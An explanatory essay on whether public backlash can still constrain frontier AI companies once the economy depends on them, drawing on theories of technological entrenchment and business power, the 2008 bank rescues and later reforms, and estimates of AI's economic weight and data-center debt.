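# Can voters still shape AI once the economy depends on it? The case for and against late regulation

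## The argument that it is too late, and the reply

Late regulation is a government's attempt to change a technology after much of the economy has come to depend on it. Regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them, may soon be late in this sense. These companies train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and often water. By October 2025, spending on data centers and their power supply was approaching the scale of the nineteenth-century railroad boom, according to the technology policy analyst Tran (2025) in *The Age of AI Anxiety*. Tran thought this spending had created strong interests opposed to oversight.

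In a 2025 survey cited in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), 72% of American adults had concerns about AI. Some observers think a broad public backlash, through votes, protest, lawsuits or pressure on officials, can no longer constrain AI companies because they have become too large, or too important to growth and national security. Others reply that governments have repeatedly changed industries that whole economies relied on.

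### Where entrenchment comes from

A technology is entrenched when so much investment, income and daily activity depend on it that it has become hard to change. Entrenchment has several sources, which work in different ways.

Sunk investment is money its owner cannot recover because it was spent on things with little other use. *Building on Momentum*, published by Paprika!, quotes the historian Thomas Hughes's observation that durable objects carry into the future the characteristics their designers gave them. A power station or data center, for example, reflects its builders' assumptions for as long as it stands.

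Users' habits can outlast the equipment. *Momentum*, a short introduction to Hughes's ideas, gives the example of the American car, which led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport. The dense cities that buses and trolleys once served no longer exist, so a return to public transport is impractical even for people who would prefer it. A firm is in a similar position if it has rebuilt its work around an AI model and no longer employs the people who used to do it.

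Jobs and savings give people a stake in a technology they may never use. *Momentum* puts the share of the French economy tied to cars at about 20%. A retiree whose pension fund holds AI shares has a reason to dislike a rule that would lower the price of those shares.

The state can come to rely on the technology as well. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported that the Trump administration issued memoranda in 2025 to speed up AI purchases across the federal government. An agency may then have to discipline a company whose model it buys and depends on.

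The remedies differ too. A government can compensate savers and keep a second supplier for its own offices, but it can't quickly restore people's lost habits or skills. Dependence on AI in general is different from dependence on one AI company. People call a company "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that they expect the government to rescue it. But if a rival's model can do the same work, customers may get through one company's failure with little trouble.

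### The argument, step by step

Those who think it is too late rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. The economy depends on AI, for investment today and for growth later.
2. Voters and investors punish officials for economic harm, so officials avoid measures that might cause it.
3. AI companies turn their wealth into political influence.
4. The harms of AI become clear only after people have adopted it widely.
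5. Foreign rivals gain when one country holds back.
6. Therefore a backlash cannot change AI's course.

Most of the theory behind these steps is decades old, and its authors were writing about power stations, factories and currencies.

### Harms that appear late: Collingridge and Hughes

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can control a technology early on but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

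Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be a mistake. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that he thought made a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A large data center has most of these features. An AI model has fewer, since its maker can change how it behaves without rebuilding the data center.

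Collingridge also described how forecasts can entrench a technology. Energy planners who fear shortages assume that demand will grow fast, and they build for it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast looks correct and the planners repeat it. He called this the hedging circle. To the planners, expanding the existing system always seems less risky than building a smaller or more varied one. Forecasts of computing demand could work the same way, though that depends on whether customers would have wanted the capacity anyway.

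Collingridge was less fatalistic than his dilemma suggests. Much of his work concerned ways to keep a technology controllable. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, favouring low fixed costs when the cost of a mistake is unknown, and continuing to scrutinise technologies after they become entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work.

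*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason for the delay. An innovation tends to bring concrete, immediate benefits to particular people and diffuse, delayed harms to everyone. By the time regulators can describe the harm, groups with an interest in the technology have formed and will defend it.

Hughes reached a similar view from the history of electric power. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he used the term "technological momentum" for a large system's tendency to continue in its established direction. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes the causes. Engineers learn one way of solving problems, factories install machinery to make the parts, and banks and investors put large sums into the equipment. Government agencies, professional societies and universities then organise themselves around the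 system and add to its momentum.

Scholars disagree about how much force it takes to change the course of such a system. According to *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018), Hughes thought it took something as large as a war, while Hirsh thought social and regulatory movements can also alter a system's momentum significantly when technological change accompanies them. If Hirsh is right, a backlash has better prospects where engineers already have an alternative to offer.

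Hughes did not believe that technology follows a fixed path. He compared London, Berlin and Chicago, which had access to much the same electrical equipment. Chicago and Berlin built a few large central power stations, while London had many small ones. He traced the differences partly to municipal boundaries and partly to the interests of large customers.

### Why officials hold back: Lindblom and Block

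Structural power is the influence a business has because officials fear the economic harm if it invests less. A business can have this power without lobbying anyone.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that markets confine what governments attempt. As Farrelly (2007) explains, Lindblom starts from the idea that a market works by inducement, since nobody can compel people to invest in industry, hire more workers or cut their prices. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage, which is a poor idea if it leads to mass unemployment and capital flight. Ordinary business decisions penalize policies that businesses dislike, and the prospect of that penalty deters governments from trying them. Lindblom had earlier written of the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies this idea to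 the dealings between Tesla's owner, Elon Musk, and the government of the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory.

The sociologist Fred Block had explained the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (later reprinted in the magazine Jacobin). Block argued that officials of any party need a reasonable level of economic activity, because taxes and borrowing depend on it and because voters turn against a government that presides over a slump. Private investors largely determine that level. Before they invest, they consider whether taxes will rise, agencies will interfere and the economy will grow. Block called the sum of these judgments "business confidence". When it falls, investment falls, unemployment rises and the government loses support. Investors therefore hold a veto over policy, which they exercise without planning to, because each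 is only looking after its own profits. Lobbying, in Block's account, is a secondary source of influence.

In Block's theory, the veto belongs to investors as a whole. A single industry shares in it only if its own spending moves the entire economy, or if other investors take its treatment as a warning to themselves. So the claim that officials will not dare to act relies heavily on the claim that the economy depends on AI.

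Block also thought that the veto failed in major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction, which is when states have expanded their powers most. In a depression, investment is already low, so the threat to withhold it loses force, while the public is demanding action. His example is Franklin Roosevelt, who took the United States off the gold standard in 1933. Capital flight would normally have followed, but investors saw no safer country to move to. On this reasoning, a crash could weaken an industry's hold on officials, and the market fall of November 2026 has made that a real possibility. But Block also expected officials to court investors again once recovery began. His essay illustrates the theory with episodes such as the fall of Salvador Allende's government in Chile, but does not test it systematically.

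### Lobbying and foreign rivals

Lobbying power is the influence a business gains by deliberate acts such as campaign spending, lobbying and advertising. The AI Now Institute gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. Much of the technology industry fought it. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were very concerned about its effect on "the innovation economy of California", and Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

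It is hard to say whether lobbying power or structural power was at work there. The companies lobbied, but the letter's argument was about the economy, and legislators might have worried about that even if no company had called them. The difference matters because limits on campaign spending would reduce lobbying power but not structural power.

The claim about rivals adds a fear about national security to the economic one. AI Now quotes the Trump administration's view that regulation is a way for the United States to "lose" an arms race, and notes that officials under President Biden had already presented AI as a contest with China. Collingridge counted competition between states, as well as between firms, among the obstacles to controlling technology. He thought that when rivals all expect the same future, they compete to reach it first and stop looking for alternatives.

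A belief of this kind can help bring about what it predicts. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has real consequences. For example, a government that is sure its rival will never accept limits on AI has little reason to propose any.

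### The reply: public attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper supplied much of the theory on the other side. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules are technical and few voters follow them, and on the whole managers got the ones they wanted. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, describes the outcomes as those favoured by business elites rather than by elected officials and mass parties. Culpepper credited the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and to the deference of legislators, and gave little weight to campaign donations.

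Executive pay, which the book also covers, drew more public attention. Culpepper's main finding, stated in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much voters care about an issue. A legislator loses nothing by deferring to the industry's experts while salience is low. Once it is high, politicians focus on their constituents, which can offset the structural advantages of business, according to a profile of Culpepper by the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

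A much larger set of cases supports the same conclusion. Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite business are often the ones voters notice. The study is weaker evidence about narrow provisions that matter to only a handful of firms, and much of AI policy consists of such provisions.

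The finding has limits. A poll in which most people say they are concerned about AI does not show that they will vote on it. FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), which summarises a journal issue on Culpepper's work, also indicates that salience is not an inherent property of an issue. Companies can try to keep the public uninterested in a subject, while campaigners can try to draw attention to it. A decade after his book, Culpepper wrote that business "continues to punch above its weight in all democracies". He described the politics of populist parties as high in volume and low in content. Such politics damages companies that rely on their reputation for expertise, but it may not produce a workable rule. And if public attention fades once a law has passed, officials and lobbyists settle the details in the quiet conditions that favour business.

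*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a historical case against the strong form of the Collingridge dilemma. In the United States and other industrial democracies, advocates of pollution and safety controls often lost the first round or two. As the industry grew, the harm became harder to deny, inventors showed that remedies were affordable, and controls eventually caught up. The article says this worked when regulators understood how the harm arose, often because it spread through familiar physical flows such as exhaust gases, and when the environment could withstand the delay. It finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define. AI is more like these harder cases than like industrial pollution.

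### The reply: fixed assets

The other half of the reply is that sunk investment also weakens the companies' position. A mature industry owns assets it cannot move, and it needs permits, land, water and power connections to keep growing.

A rule that would stop investors from building a data center can still leave an existing one worth running. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and earns $1.4 billion a year after running costs, and investors want a 10% return, or $1 billion a year. A new rule would cost the owner $600 million a year. If the government announces the rule before construction, expected earnings fall to $800 million and nobody builds. If it announces the rule afterwards, the owner complies, because staying open still earns $800 million a year and closing earns nothing.

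This does not refute Block's argument, which concerns a veto over future investment. An owner who complies today may build the next data center elsewhere. The government's hold also weakens as processors age and the owner has to decide whether to replace them. It is strongest where the company has few other places to go, and weakest over software, which is easy to move across borders.

Companies themselves treat permits as a constraint. AI Now reports that in November 2024 a coalition that included technology lobbyists and fossil fuel companies told Congress that American leadership in innovation depended on faster permits for energy projects. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate the need, but they would be unlikely to push for faster permits if permits were only a formality.

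In Victorian Britain, apprehensive local councils held up electrification for years, according to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, American Heritage's interview with Hughes. In his view, the British were protecting local government from large regional systems. The delay left London with a patchwork of small stations that impeded its industry, while Chicago's output grew quickly. The councils' success shows how much a local veto can do, but they acted while electric power was young, so it is weak evidence about an industry that people already depend on.

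### Stopping, steering and slowing

People who argue about whether a backlash can "work" often have different outcomes in mind. Stopping a technology means ending its use or ending new construction. Steering it means changing its design, price, location, ownership or permitted uses while people keep using it. Slowing it means delaying its spread, without necessarily changing what companies build.

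Sovacool and colleagues describe three related phases for large systems that are past their period of growth. In reconfiguration, a system adapts while the same organisations stay in charge. In contestation, outsiders challenge that control. In decline, quality or volume falls and those who ran the system lose control of it, as happened with electric streetcars in the United States. The phases can overlap, so a system may be adapting in one place while shrinking in another.

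The categories also overlap in practice. A moratorium, a temporary legal halt, slows construction if it expires but stops it if legislators keep renewing it. A safety standard steers an industry that can afford to meet it and may close one that cannot. Slowing also helps with the Collingridge dilemma, because it gives people time to learn about a technology's harms before it is fully entrenched.

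The "too late" argument is stronger against a ban than against moderate rules. If hospitals and banks cannot work without AI, banning it would do great damage, but requiring a safety test or making data centers pay for their own power lines would not necessarily do as much. To conclude that a backlash cannot change AI's course at all, one must also assume that officials will treat even moderate rules as a threat to investment. Whether a government should use whatever power it has is a separate question.

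### What would count as evidence

Each step of the argument makes a prediction that events could bear out or contradict.

| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The economy depends on AI | A drop in AI investment costs jobs and output far outside the industry, and customers have no substitute | Other investment fills the gap, and customers switch suppliers or methods within months |
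| Officials fear economic harm | Officials drop rules after warnings about investment, even where nobody lobbied | Officials keep a rule through a downturn and win re-election |
| Companies turn wealth into influence | Companies that outspend their opponents win against clear public opinion | Expensive campaigns fail once voters take notice |
| Harms become clear only after adoption | The main harms surprise informed critics | Critics described the harms early, and precisely enough to write a rule |
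| Rivals gain from restraint | Investment, staff or customers move to countries with looser rules | Rivals adopt similar rules, or companies follow the strictest rule everywhere |
| A backlash cannot change AI's course | After years of pressure, companies build and sell what they had planned | Products, prices, sites or pace change in ways the companies resisted |

A new law alone does not settle the question in the last row, because it may only require what companies already do. Companies also sometimes change course for commercial reasons and let campaigners take the credit. Researchers can estimate the effect of public pressure by comparing what the industry did with what it would probably have done otherwise, judging from its earlier plans or from places where no backlash occurred.

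Structural power is the hardest part to observe because much of its effect is to keep bills from being introduced. A legislature may introduce few bills because officials fear losing investment, or because few voters have asked for anything. These explanations are easier to tell apart when voters are clearly demanding action and investors are openly threatening to leave.

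## Banks in 2008: rescued, then regulated

People called banks "too big to fail" long before The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* applied the phrase to AI companies. In 2008 the United States government rescued several of the country's largest financial companies, and in 2010 Congress imposed stricter rules on them. Some people take the rescue as proof that indispensable companies escape control, since the government paid to keep them in business. Others think it gave the government the opportunity and the right to regulate them.

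### How a bank becomes too big to fail

Banks borrow money for short periods and use it to buy assets that are hard to sell quickly at full price. Before 2008 the extreme cases were five investment banks: Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Each borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars overnight through repurchase agreements, or repos, as the Stanford economist Duffie explained in *Prone to Fail* (2018). In a repo, the bank handed over securities such as bonds as collateral for cash. The next morning it returned the cash with interest, took back the securities, and had to find a new loan by the end of the day.

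These banks had little money of their own to absorb losses. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of assets and has borrowed $97 billion to buy them. If the assets lose 3% of their value, the shareholders' $3 billion is gone, and any further loss falls on the lenders. An overnight lender who fears this can refuse to lend again the next day. Once a few lenders do so, the others have reason to stop lending too before the bank runs out of cash, and the bank faces a run.

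A run on one bank can spread to others because the bank has to sell securities quickly, which lowers the price of similar securities that other banks own. Before 2008, many repos also passed through just two banks, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon, which lent the borrowers up to $2.8 trillion during each working day. If one large borrower had failed, these two banks might have had to stop lending to the rest.

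Nobody had a safe way to close a large bank, and derivatives added to the danger. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or another company's default. Bankruptcy law froze most claims on a failed company, but it let holders of derivatives and repos end their contracts at once and keep the collateral.

Lenders understood this and expected the government to step in, so they charged very little for the risk. Cheap loans made it profitable for the banks to borrow more, and the total assets of the five investment banks and the four largest commercial banks tripled in the decade before the crisis. Duffie doubts that the bankers themselves were counting on a rescue. Low interest rates on their loans were enough to encourage them to borrow. As the banks grew, their failure would have done more damage, which gave lenders even more reason to expect a rescue.

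### Measuring the hidden subsidy

The hidden subsidy is what a bank saves because its lenders expect the government to rescue it. It does not appear in any budget, so economists have to infer it from prices. The International Monetary Fund compared three ways of doing this in its financial stability report (IMF, 2014).

The simplest way to estimate the subsidy that large banks get from the prospect of a rescue is to compare the interest that large and small banks pay on their bonds. The IMF economists thought this misleading, because a large bank may pay less if it is more efficient, or more if the prospect of a rescue has encouraged it to take risks. For most of the preceding decade, this method gave a negative subsidy in the United States, meaning that large banks paid more than small ones.

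Another method uses credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. It assumes that a rescue protects lenders but not shareholders, so share prices reflect the chance that a bank gets into trouble but not the chance that the government repays its lenders. Economists use share prices to calculate what the insurance would cost if nobody expected a rescue. The actual price is lower, and the difference is the value of the expected rescue.

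The third method uses credit ratings. Rating agencies assess how strong a bank is on its own and how much government support it could expect. Economists estimate how much that support raises the bank's overall rating, and how much interest the better rating saves the bank.

The swap and rating methods both gave a saving of about 0.15 percentage points a year for large American banks in 2013. On $1 trillion of debt, that is $1.5 billion a year. The IMF's estimates of the subsidy for 2011–12 ranged from $15 billion to $70 billion for the most important American banks together, and from $90 billion to $300 billion for those in the euro area. Because these ranges are so wide, the estimates are better evidence that a subsidy existed than of its size.

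### The rescues

On March 13, 2008, Bear Stearns told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, that it would run out of money the next day. The Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC* describes the rescue. The central bank lent $12.9 billion on Friday and was repaid with interest on Monday. Over the weekend, JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns but was wary of taking on all of its mortgage assets, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $29 billion to a new company that bought some of them. That company repaid the loan in 2012 and eventually gained about $2.5 billion, according to the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions*. The rescue protected Bear Stearns's lenders, but its shareholders lost almost all of their investment.

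In September the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. This shocked lenders who had expected a rescue and deepened the panic. One money market fund, which many investors treated as safe as cash, disclosed losses on Lehman's debt. Within days investors withdrew more than $300 billion from similar funds, including some that held little or no Lehman debt. These funds were a main source of overnight loans to the other investment banks. Lehman's failure is the closest thing to a test of refusing to rescue such a company, though housing losses were already spreading and would have done harm anyway.

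The government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) the same week. AIG had sold credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities to several major banks, which would have suffered if AIG could not pay. The central bank and the Treasury eventually committed $182 billion, and the government eventually owned 92% of AIG's common shares, according to the U.S. Treasury.

The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Many voters were furious, and on September 29 the House of Representatives rejected the bill. Share prices plunged that day, and by October 3 both chambers had passed a revised version. Investors' fear influenced Congress more than voters' anger did, much as Block's theory of business confidence would predict.

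### What the rescues cost

The Treasury paid out $444 billion through TARP and lost $31 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's final count (CBO 2024). That count leaves out a program of about $1 billion for community lenders.

| Part of TARP | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks | $205 billion | $16 billion gain |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | $8 billion gain |
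| AIG | $68 billion | $15 billion cost |
| Car industry | $80 billion | $12 billion cost |
| Investment partnerships | $19 billion | $3 billion gain |
| Help for homeowners with mortgages | $31 billion | $31 billion cost |

Most of the money for homeowners was given as grants, so the government never expected it back. The Treasury reports a $22.7 billion gain on the AIG rescue because its figure includes the central bank's share. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* explains that TARP lost money on AIG, but the central bank's assistance earned more than enough to cover the loss.

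The rescues had a cost even when companies repaid the money. If the government guarantees a shaky company's debts and the company survives, the government pays nothing, but a private insurer would have charged a high price for the same guarantee. In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, Lucas (2019) counted such benefits across all the American rescues of the crisis and estimated their value at about $500 billion, or 3.5% of the country's output in 2009. The largest direct beneficiaries were the companies' unsecured creditors (lenders without collateral). Lenders of this kind had helped the banks grow too big to fail by lending to them cheaply.

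### The rules that followed

Before the crisis, the government had been reluctant to regulate these companies. In 1998 one regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, moved to regulate derivatives that banks traded privately. The Treasury secretary, the head of the central bank and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) urged Congress to block it. Opponents feared that the rules would create legal uncertainty or drive the trade to London. Congress deregulated the market in 2000.

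The five investment banks had also been able to choose their supervisor, and they chose the SEC, which by 2008 had 21 employees overseeing all five. Duffie estimates that the Federal Reserve had about 19 for each important company it supervised. When Fed staff asked financial firms why they had chosen other supervisors, the main reason firms gave was that the Fed's supervision was so thorough. In the panic of September 2008, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley needed access to the Fed's support, so they became bank holding companies and accepted the supervision they had avoided. Under government ownership, AIG sold businesses until it was little more than half its former size.

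These episodes are good evidence that a rescue can give a government the chance to control companies. The government got what it wanted because the companies needed its help immediately.

The wider rules came in July 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act with unemployment still above 9%. Large banks had to meet stricter capital requirements, funding more of their assets with shareholders' money and less with debt. They also had to undergo stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and to write plans for their own orderly closure. Regulators gained the power to take over a large financial firm that was failing and make its lenders bear losses, while temporarily stopping holders of derivatives from ending their contracts. The act also cut TARP's ceiling to $475 billion, according to CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program*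 (2020).

It is hard to say how much public anger contributed to this. The rescue was unpopular. The Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010) called it "widely reviled" while reporting that its expected cost had fallen sharply. But the crisis had also frightened officials, and many had changed their minds. Alan Greenspan, who had argued as head of the central bank that markets would discipline banks, told Congress that he had been mistaken. The G20, a group of major economies, agreed on related reforms, so pressure from American voters cannot fully explain the changes.

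The rules left banks better able to absorb losses. Duffie cites a measure that divides a bank's equity, the shareholders' stake, by a typical yearly change in the value of its assets. For the largest financial companies it averaged about 0.3 from 2002 to 2008, so a loss about a third as large as a typical yearly change could have wiped out the shareholders. From 2013 the figure was between 0.8 and 1.0.

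The derivatives market also survived regulation. Daily trading in interest-rate derivatives rose from $1.7 trillion in 2007 to $2.7 trillion in 2016, though these are worldwide totals and do not show whether New York lost business to London. About three-quarters of standard swaps, a common type of derivative, now pass through clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if either defaults. Clearinghouses have become so important that Duffie calls them the new "too big to fail" companies.

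### Did the hidden subsidy shrink?

The rescues at first made the too-big-to-fail problem worse. They removed most doubt that governments would save large banks, and some rescues created even larger banks. JPMorgan Chase absorbed both Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, all with direct or indirect government support.

The subsidy then fell from its crisis peak. The IMF economists found that insuring the debt of the largest American banks became significantly more expensive when President Obama presented the reform bill, which suggests that investors thought a rescue less likely. Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), from the New York Fed's research blog, uses share prices to estimate how much less large banks around the world paid to raise money from shareholders because investors expected a rescue. The advantage was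 1.57% a year before the crisis, 2.37% between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37% afterwards, only slightly below its pre-crisis level. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021), by an international body of financial authorities, found that the advantage was still at least as high as before 2007, but cautioned that the pre-crisis figures may be a poor benchmark because markets were underestimating risk.

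A lower subsidy can mean that banks have become less likely to fail, or that investors no longer expect the government to save a failing bank. *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that large American banks borrowed more cheaply than small ones in 2008 and 2009 in all 42 of its statistical models. In more than half of the models, large banks paid more than small ones to borrow from 2011 to 2013. But when GAO assumed that banks were as risky as they had been in the crisis, the large banks' advantage tended to return. The expectation of a rescue may therefore matter much more to lenders in a panic than in calm years.

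Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) found in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that, after adjusting for the risk of insolvency, six of the largest American banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow from professional investors after the crisis than before it. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), market prices before 2008 implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses, compared with 10% to 20% afterwards. Investors had become less confident of a rescue but still thought one very likely.

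### Looser rules and Silicon Valley Bank

Duffie warned in 2018 that the resolve of legislators and regulators would weaken as memories of the crisis faded. That May, Congress had already raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter rules, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, was among those that benefited.

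By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 that the government insures, so customers had good reason to run. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Fearing runs on other banks, the government then guaranteed even the uninsured deposits. The bank had been small enough to avoid the strictest rules, but the government still judged its failure too dangerous to leave to the normal process for failed banks. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, and concluded that the looser rules for banks of this size had made supervision less effective.

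Unlike the 2008 rescue, the one that followed Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 did not lead to lasting new controls. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks, and the industry campaigned hard against them. Regulators had still not adopted the proposal in November 2025, when they lowered a different requirement, the minimum capital that the largest banks must hold regardless of how risky their assets are. A change of president helps explain the reversal, and so does weaker public attention. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 crisis, while few voters lost anything when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

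## AI companies: would the government rescue them, and can it act against them?

In 2008 the failure of a large bank could have cut off lending across the economy within days. AI companies have no depositors and do not depend on overnight loans. People who call them indispensable cite their spending, which supports other businesses, and the shares and debt that investors now hold.

### How much of the economy depends on AI

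Estimates of how much AI contributes to the American economy differ more than tenfold. In November 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, put the industry at 3.6% of the economy (Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*). Earlier that month the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3% (Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*).

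Schiff did not name a source for his figure, but it matches a projection in *Financing the AI Buildout*, where Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated that investment in American data centers would average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032 if companies completed the capacity he expects. If Schiff took the number from there, he mistook a forecast of yearly investment for the industry's present size. Zitron (2026), in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, had already criticized a Wall Street Journal chart of the same projection because most of the years it covered were still to come. He preferred a Goldman Sachs estimate for 2026 alone.

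| Source | Percentage of US GDP | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 3.6% | Projected yearly investment, averaged over 2025–2032 |
| Furman | 2.5% | Current yearly spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment |
| Goldman Sachs, quoted by Zitron | 1.9% | Projected AI investment in 2026 |
| Furman | 1.3% | The part of current spending that exceeds the 2015–2022 trend |
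| Furman | 0.6% | Increase in GDP from the buildout and the stock market boom together |
| Furman | 0.3% | Increase in GDP from the buildout alone |

Furman's figures show how very large spending on data centers can have a small effect on GDP. Companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment in them. Roughly half of that is in line with the earlier trend, so he counts only the rest as the boom. He then assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending goes on imports, including about 90% of spending on computers but only 10% of spending on construction. If an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing.

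Economists also have to decide what to count as AI. Official statistics have no category for it, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains, so economists estimate it from investment and trade data. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI-related investment gave an outsized boost to demand in the first three quarters of 2025, but demand includes spending on imports.

Other estimates measure AI's share of growth, which can be large even when its share of the economy is small. Suppose output grows from $100 to $102 while AI investment grows from $1 to $2. AI investment is only about 2% of the economy, but its increase accounts for half of the growth. If three-quarters of that increase is spent on imported equipment, AI's share of the growth falls to one-eighth.

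Furman calculated earlier in Fortune (2025) that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He added that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported a much lower estimate. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credited AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

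Some other kinds of investment might recover if spending on AI slowed. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while investment in housing fell 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blamed data centers for squeezing out home building. Furman reports that nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers and power, fell 13% in a year. AI may not have caused all of that decline, but builders and home buyers could gain from lower interest rates if the boom ended.

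The economy depends on AI more through the stock market than through construction. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. People spend more when their shares are worth more, and in Furman's simulation this extra spending roughly doubles the boom's effect on GDP. He estimates that if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which he describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

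That forecast may be too mild. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In *What If?*, a collection of simulations with the same model, he cautions that it represents the financial system poorly and can understate the effects of a shock. Much of the damage in the 2008 crisis spread through the financial system.

Businesses depend less on AI tools than these investment figures might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that use was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and that the effects on employment and productivity had so far been small. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, and use has probably grown since. For now, a sudden fall in AI investment would do more harm than the loss of the tools.

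### The debt behind data centers

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the cash their businesses generate.

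The companies and their partners have borrowed to cover the gap. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve included a section on data center debt in its financial stability report. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowing tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023. It made up about 31% of the year's new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put the outstanding public debt at more than $1.1 trillion and could not fully measure private loans.

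Seven large technology companies had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. More than $1 trillion was for signed leases that had not yet started. The rest was in guarantees and in take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for a service even if it no longer needs it.

One kind of guarantee covers the future value of equipment. Suppose a chip maker promises a lender that $1 billion of chips will still be worth $400 million in three years. If they are then worth only $150 million, the chip maker owes the lender $250 million. It would probably have to pay when demand for AI was weak and it was selling fewer new chips.

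The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, not a forecast of losses. It is not discounted for payments due many years from now, and in return the companies would receive computing power or buildings that still have some value. The Fed cautioned against comparing the figure directly with debt.

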